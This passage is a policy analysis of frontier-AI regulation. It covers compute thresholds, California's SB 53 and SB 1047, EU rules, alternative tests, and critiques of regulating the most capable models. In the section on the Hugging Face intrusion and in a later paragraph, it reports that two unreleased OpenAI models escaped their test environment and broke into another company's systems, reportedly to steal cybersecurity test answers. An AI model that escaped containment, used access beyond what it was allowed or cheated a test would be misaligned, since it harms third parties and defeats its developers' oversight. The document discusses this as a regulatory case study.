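Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher who co-wrote the 2023 paper, became a prominent critic of compute thresholds a year later. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker argued that governments had chosen their numbers without showing that risk changes at those levels, and that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and shifting quickly. Small models kept overtaking much larger ones. One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B (2023), which the far smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed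 the next year. Parameter counts exaggerate the difference in training compute, since developers now train small models on far more text, but the difference is still large. By the formula, Falcon's 3.5 trillion training tokens imply about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Llama's 15 trillion about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as much. Hooker recommended thresholds that change as models improve, combined with other indicators of risk.

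Defenders of compute mostly accept that it is a crude measure but argue that it is adequate for a limited purpose. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler want regulators to use it to decide which models deserve a closer look, and to rely on other evidence when deciding what a developer must do about them. California's working group took a similar view in 2025. According to the news article *California is trying to regulate its AI giants*, the group called compute an "initial filter" that can cheaply identify companies for greater scrutiny, but thought that risk evaluations and assessments of a model's effects after release were key.

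Using training compute as a first filter works well against over-inclusion, because regulators can examine a harmless model that crosses the threshold and exempt it with little burden. It works much less well against under-inclusion, because nobody examines the models that fall below the threshold. Regulators therefore need to be able to exempt harmless models above the threshold and add dangerous ones below it. The EU allows developers to rebut the presumption that applies above its threshold, and the Commission can designate models below it. California's SB 53 provides neither procedure, so compute alone determines whether a model is covered, even though defenders of compute thresholds propose them only as a first filter.

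### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily.

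It would be natural to blame the compute line, but the law's definition of an incident is almost certainly the reason. SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
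- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A break-in that injures nobody and does far less than $1 billion of damage fails the first three tests, regardless of the model's training compute. The fourth is arguable because the models got past OpenAI's controls, but it requires both deception of the developer and evidence of catastrophic risk. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, likewise describes the reporting duty as generally depending on injuries or damages. It is unclear from the case whether the models' training compute was above 10^26, but the reporting duty would probably not have applied even with a threshold of 10^25 or none.

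SB 1047 had the same 10^26 figure but defined an incident more broadly. It would have covered a model acting autonomously without a user's request if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been harmed. Senator Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake.

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. These changes would affect when the duties start and which events count, but not the compute threshold.

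California has meanwhile pursued the case outside SB 53's reporting rules. In November, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public about how unsafe its products were and that its poor security had made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

Two days later the state published its recommendations for new legislation. The Governor of California summarised them as state-set baseline standards for "all AI companies", with independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state would also expand incident reporting and gain the power to order emergency shutdowns. Taken literally, the proposal would drop the compute threshold for the basic duties. But the governor's office also described it as oversight of "powerful AI models", so lawmakers could still reserve the heavier duties for a smaller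 group. Gillian Hadfield, another co-author of the 2023 paper, was one of the four outside experts who advised on the recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Alternatives to a fixed 10^26 line

| Test | What it would add | Main cost |
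|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP for large developers | Efficient models between 10^25 and 10^26 | More harmless models; depends on a good test of company size |
| A line that falls as efficiency improves | Models as capable as those once above 10^26 | The category keeps growing |
| Capability tests | Distilled and specialised models | Results come after training; testing is expensive |
| Comparison with the current best models | Leading models, however little compute they took | Older dangerous models drop out; hard to apply in advance |
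| Company spending or size | A large developer's smaller and internal models | Misses small firms with dangerous models |

The simplest change is to lower the compute threshold. Anthropic has proposed 10^25 FLOP for large developers, in a draft bill that circulated in Congress in October 2026. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, replied that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he added at the end of November that 10^25 is about one hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, and that large companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones.

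Sacks is right that 10^25 no longer marks the top of the field. It is also within reach of a well-funded start-up. The 2023 paper estimated that the compute for a 10^26 run would cost close to $100 million or more, which implies about $10 million for 10^25 at the prices of the time. But whether start-ups would have duties depends on how the bill defines a large developer. With SB 53's revenue test of $500 million, few of them would. The comparison with 10^27 shows how much compute the largest models use, but McCandlish's disclosure suggests that a dangerous model could need much less.

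A lower threshold would go out of date as the current one has, so some lawmakers have tried to write one that adjusts automatically. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 also covered any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. With efficiency tripling each year, that clause would by now cover models trained with as little as about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is almost exactly the threshold Anthropic wants. The Assembly replaced the clause with the $100 million cost minimum.

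Regulators could change the threshold instead, as the Commission can in the EU. This would be harder for American federal agencies than it once was. The Supreme Court has ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, and it now expects clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of major importance. An agency would therefore need a statute that plainly allows it to change the threshold. Regulators would also have to decide whether to raise the threshold to cover fewer models or lower it to guard against danger.

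Capability tests measure what a model can do instead of inferring it from training compute. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks in question, and update it regularly. Such a test could cover a distilled model, or a small one that is unusually good at biology, and exempt a large one without the relevant capabilities. But the results come too late to decide how well to guard the weights during training, and they depend on how hard the testers try. Capability tests therefore work better as a second stage after a compute threshold than as a replacement for it, at least for duties that begin before release.

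A threshold set relative to the current best models would keep the category small as compute grows, and it would include a leading model that took only 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. But last year's leading models would drop out, as they do under the Bletchley definition, so a law about catastrophic harm would also need a fixed floor.

The last alternative is to regulate companies instead of models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose selecting companies by, for instance, how much they spend on AI research and development. They argue that much of the risk comes from what a developer does as a whole, including how it secures its systems and uses unreleased models internally, and that a company's spending is more stable than the techniques for building a capable model. A developer could not avoid its obligations by training more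 efficiently or by distilling its own large model into a small one. Michigan's House Bill 4668 takes this approach, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. The bill has no compute threshold and covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model.

SB 53's revenue test is a partial step, but it applies only to companies that also cross the compute threshold. Revenue is also a poor measure for a laboratory that raises billions from investors before it sells anything, which is an argument for using spending instead. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list which companies to cover among the choices California still has to make in implementing the law. A spending test would cover most of Anthropic's 2026 models and any similar ones from its large rivals. It would not cover a small firm that distilled one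 of those models for a few hundred thousand dollars, but neither would any compute threshold high enough to exempt ordinary start-ups.

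## Objections to regulating the most capable models as a class

Some critics would object to regulating the most capable models as a class even if regulators could pick out exactly the general-purpose models they meant to cover. Some think lawmakers should regulate the uses of AI instead. Others think the category distracts from harms people already suffer, protects large companies, or leaves out specialised models that are just as dangerous.

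### Regulating uses instead of models

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that the danger of an output usually depends on information the model doesn't have. For example, a phishing email may mention a close deadline and ask the recipient to open a malicious attachment. The text is that of an ordinary email, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, most questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about ordinary synthetic biology. Even a model that never stated a falsehood could help a propagandist, who could have it summarise true news stories and then add the misleading context separately.

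Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, where attackers use its output. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. Traditional safety engineering also starts from where a system will be used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which engineers assess for particular roads, speed limits and weather. The paper contrasts this "downstream" work with "upstream" work on frontier models, which looks for dangerous abilities independently of any application.

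In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argues that the law should regulate the use of a model, especially in high-risk settings such as medicine, and not its training. Similarly, if someone commits blackmail by email, the law punishes the blackmailer and not the computer's manufacturer.

Anderljung and colleagues accept much of the premise, writing that risk is often contextual and that understanding a model's capabilities is not enough. The disagreement is more about who can act. An email provider can filter phishing because it handles the messages, but no one is in that position for every use of a general model, and a developer can't recall a model after publishing its weights.

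Narayanan and Kapoor's own recommendations partly answer this reply. They note that a company hosting a model can review hundreds of queries from one account, which makes misuse much easier to spot than from a single request. They would require hosts to monitor and report misuse. They also want outside experts to test state-of-the-art models for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, since developers have little incentive to discover misuse they can't prevent. A government that wanted to guarantee such testing would have to decide which models are state of the art and secure access to them, which is already a modest form of frontier regulation.

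Howard goes further, arguing that developing a model "cannot be a harmful activity" because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 is a counterexample. OpenAI had not released the models involved, and according to *Frontier Panic* (Wakefield 2026), the attack was meant to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Howard could reply that testing a model counts as using it, but this use took place inside the developer's own company, where rules for hospitals or police forces don't apply.

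*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) sensibly argues that some safety measures should apply to the model and others to the system or its deployment. The objection that safety is not a property of models is strong against any rule that requires a developer to show that nobody can misuse its model. SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk came fairly close to such a rule. But duties to protect weights, test for new capabilities and report incidents make sense even if no model can be made safe in itself, and SB 53 consists mostly of such duties.

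### The word "frontier" and present harms

Other critics object to the term "frontier AI" and to the priorities that come with it. *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), an essay on the blog Schneier on Security, argues that Americans historically used the idea of a frontier to justify land grabs and exploitation, and that AI companies could do the same. Gina Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, called for rejecting the term. Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, list "hype" among the current definitions of frontier AI. They summarise this view as claiming that frontier AI is hypothetical and that talk of existential risk draws attention away from AI's actual harms.

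The Bletchley summit attracted much of this criticism. Jack Stilgoe, who studies responsible innovation and took part in the summit, complained beforehand that the government had let industry set the agenda (Making Science Public, *Frontier AI*, 2023). Afterwards, an opinion piece from AlgoSoc (2023), a Dutch research programme, described the policy discussion as increasingly like "safety washing".

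The claim that the danger is only hypothetical has become harder to defend since models began breaking into real companies' systems, although nothing on the scale of the severe harms described in the 2023 paper has followed. The complaint about attention doesn't depend on that claim, because a real risk can still take up more than its share of lawmakers' time.

Anderljung and colleagues anticipated this complaint. They called frontier regulation "one part of a broader policy portfolio" and said that governments should urgently address the risks of existing systems. Toner and Fist warned that algorithmic discrimination and job displacement do not arise mainly from the most advanced models, so a government that regulated only those models would neglect these harms. Some critics also reject a choice between short-term and long-term risks. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025),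 written for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp say they take both seriously but argue that talk of superintelligence weakens governance. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) calls the picture of two opposed camps a caricature, and points out that "near-term" is a poor label for bias and inequality because they will last a long time.

Anyone can say that other policies matter too, so what legislatures have done is better evidence. If frontier laws crowded out other AI laws, places with frontier laws should have fewer rules on discrimination and data, but so far they don't. The Center for Data Innovation points to California's rules on automated decision-making and Illinois's amendments to its Human Rights Act, and both states also have frontier laws. Colorado has a statute on automated decisions but no frontier law. The EU put its rules for high-risk uses and for the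 most capable models in the same act.

This evidence counts against a strong version of the crowding-out argument, but it can't show what these legislatures would have done if nobody had proposed frontier laws. Critics are also right that frontier laws do almost nothing about present harms. Discrimination, however widespread, doesn't meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the EU's code of practice limits systemic risk to four areas: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

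Crowding out is more plausible in Congress, where few AI bills advance. If the Great American AI Act's override of state AI laws also covered state rules on discrimination and data, a federal deal on frontier models could directly displace the protections these critics care about.

### Incumbents, concentrated power and open release

Howard's essay began as a review of the 2023 paper, meant to find its weaknesses. Anderljung and Jade Leung, another lead author, supplied drafts, and their co-author Yonadav Shavit helped Howard strengthen the critique. Its central argument is that regulation could concentrate power in the hands of developers. Since nobody can guarantee that a general model is harmless, regulators who insist on safety will allow the public only a restricted service, such as a chatbot. The developer's staff will still have the full model, which they can modify and use to build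 better ones. If AI becomes extremely powerful, they will have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments that regulate them. Others will then try to steal the model or train their own, which cost about $100 million in 2023. Howard thinks that stopping them would require surveillance of computing on an unacceptable scale.

Howard argues that if AI's progress levels off, the proposed rules will be unnecessary and may cause some regulatory capture (regulators serving the industry they supervise), but "we can live with it". In Howard's view, the rules would do serious harm if AI instead becomes the most powerful technology in history. Supporters of the category can't easily dismiss this argument, because it applies to exactly the future they want to prepare for.

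But companies already keep their best models private for commercial reasons. Howard describes other forces that concentrate power, such as Google's data and its own chips, and the use of strong models to build stronger ones. Regulation could add to these forces, especially if new entrants needed a licence to match the best existing models. The 2023 paper also warned that licensing could centralise power and that governments could abuse their control over AI. It suggested subsidies for smaller developers, intervention against abuses of market dominance, and "cooling off" periods before regulators go to work for the companies they supervised.

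These remedies were only suggestions, and some of the authors had a conflict of interest. Eight of the 24 listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere, and Shavit did the work as a contractor for OpenAI. These ties are a good reason to read the paper sceptically where the companies' interests differ from the public's, above all on licensing, since established companies would gain from a licence that newcomers can't afford. They don't refute the argument about unexpected capabilities or stolen weights, which outsiders can check. The authors also did not all take the same position afterwards. Hooker, who was at Cohere's research lab, became a leading critic of compute thresholds.

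The laws that followed don't look much like a barrier to new competitors. SB 53 requires no licence, and its revenue test puts the heaviest duties on the incumbents. OpenAI lobbied against it. Capture can also produce rules that are too weak, which is closer to the bias towards "pro-industry positions" described in the 2023 paper. There is more evidence for this kind of capture, such as the late amendments that weakened SB 53. Industry influence would explain them, although legislators may have had other reasons.

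None of this addresses Howard's concern about concentrated power. Chatham House calls such concentration a fundamental AI risk that only wider access and more democratic control can reduce. Frontier laws provide little of either. SB 53's confidential reports on internal use inform the state but do not give the public more access.

Open release is the hardest part of the dispute. Howard argues that open models let far more people find threats and build defences, as open-source software has done for security. Anderljung and colleagues agreed that open release can be an important public good, but wanted developers to withhold potentially dangerous capabilities until they could show that deployment was safe. They compared this to how security researchers keep a vulnerability secret until the affected company has had time to fix it. But a company can usually fix a vulnerability within months,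 whereas nobody may ever find a way to make a dangerous capability safe in a model that anyone can retrain. So Howard is probably right that their standard, applied strictly, would rule out open release for some frontier models.

Whether restricting open models is justified depends on how much they add to what attackers can already do. Narayanan and Kapoor report that they and a larger group found little added risk from open models that detect software vulnerabilities automatically, but substantial added risk from those used to make sexual images of people without their consent. The finding on vulnerabilities is from 2024 or earlier, before models could break into a company's systems on their own, so regulators shouldn't rely on it now. Lawmakers have so far been cautious about restricting open models. SB 53 doesn't prohibit any release, open or closed. The EU AI Act exempts open-source models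 from some documentation duties, but withdraws the exemption from models with systemic risk.

### Dangerous models that are not general

The category also leaves out narrow models, an objection that contributed to Newsom's veto of SB 1047. The main concern is biological design tools, which help scientists design proteins or predict how a genetic change will affect an organism. Toner and Fist gave the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and could pose serious risks in a more advanced form. They left open how to treat such models and doubted that one regulatory structure could cover everything.

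Anderljung and colleagues answered that existing law should already cover anyone who deliberately builds a dangerous narrow model, and that closing any gaps would be "appropriate and urgent". This argument works for a laboratory that sets out to design poisons, but less well for a tool built for medicine. The developer of a drug-discovery system like the one in the paper's example may intend no harm and, like a chatbot's developer, may not know who will use it.

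Liability is also a limited remedy for harm from narrow models. According to the paper's appendix, frontier regulation is for harms so serious that remedies after the event will be insufficient. A pandemic would be just as serious if a narrow model had helped design the pathogen. Narrow models can also spread as general ones do. One of the paper's examples of proliferation is AlphaFold 2, which other researchers matched about two years after its announcement with a freely available model trained on much less data.

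Narrow and general models differ mainly in how predictable their capabilities are. Someone testing a protein-design model has a fair idea of what to look for, while a general model might be good at almost anything. Lawmakers can therefore write a rule for a particular kind of narrow model, as Biden's executive order did by setting a lower threshold for models trained on biological data. This supports the view that narrow models need separate rules. But the order has been revoked and the state laws have no equivalent, so excluding narrow models from frontier regulation is harder to defend in practice than in theory.

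Frontier laws may indirectly address some of the risk from biological design tools. Anderljung and colleagues note that a model's abilities depend on the tools it can use, so a developer could test whether a general model would let a novice operate a biological design tool. Such a test wouldn't cover an expert who uses the tool directly.

For that case, the 2023 paper favoured having DNA manufacturers screen orders for dangerous sequences, a safeguard outside the model. Howard likewise proposed securing laboratories and DNA printers. Screening works regardless of which model, if any, produced the design. But it is weakest against sequences unlike any known pathogen, which a good design tool might produce.
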